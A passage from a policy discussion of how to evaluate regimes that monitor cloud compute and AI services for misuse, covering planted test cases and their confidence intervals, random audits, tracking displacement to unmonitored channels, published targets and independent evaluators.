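Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If a company catches 25 of 50 planted cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 36% to 64%. With 200 tests and the same catch rate, it narrows to about 43% to 57%. The testers should also include innocent cases that look suspicious, such as a real virologist with an unusual request, to measure how the company treats them. Planted cases can't measure deterrence, because the testers have already decided to go ahead.

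#### Random audits and unwatched places

Random audits can find violations that the screen missed, and they work well when those violations are fairly common. If 2% of customers have given a false address, an audit of 1,000 should find about 20. Random audits are almost useless for very rare violations. If an audit of 1,000 customers finds no dangerous ones, auditors can conclude only that there are probably fewer than 300 among 100,000. Auditors could find more by concentrating on accounts that scored just below the threshold for an alert, as long as they also check some low-scoring accounts at random.

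Evaluators also need to know what happens outside the monitored channel. Besides tracking the black-market price of chips, they could follow criminal forums to see which AI models people recommend for avoiding refusals. With legal permission, they could run a fake chip reseller or an AI service that appears unmonitored, and count how often people approach it before and after a new rule. If approaches increased just as bans rose elsewhere, displacement would be a likely explanation.

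#### Targets

Regulators should choose the measures of success and publish the targets before the regime starts, because afterwards they could present almost any number as good news. Publishing the targets in advance is more important than the exact numbers. For example, a rule might require cloud providers to detect at least 60% of planted cases within a day and suspend no more than one lawful customer in 10,000 each year. If the providers miss the targets for two years, the rule could lapse unless legislators renew it.

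The evaluators should not be the people who run the system. The polygraph committee wanted a substantial part of future research to go to organisations that had no operational responsibility for lie detection and were not committed to a particular technique. In AI monitoring, that would exclude the companies that sell location checks, the AI developers that screen their own users and the agencies whose budgets depend on the results.
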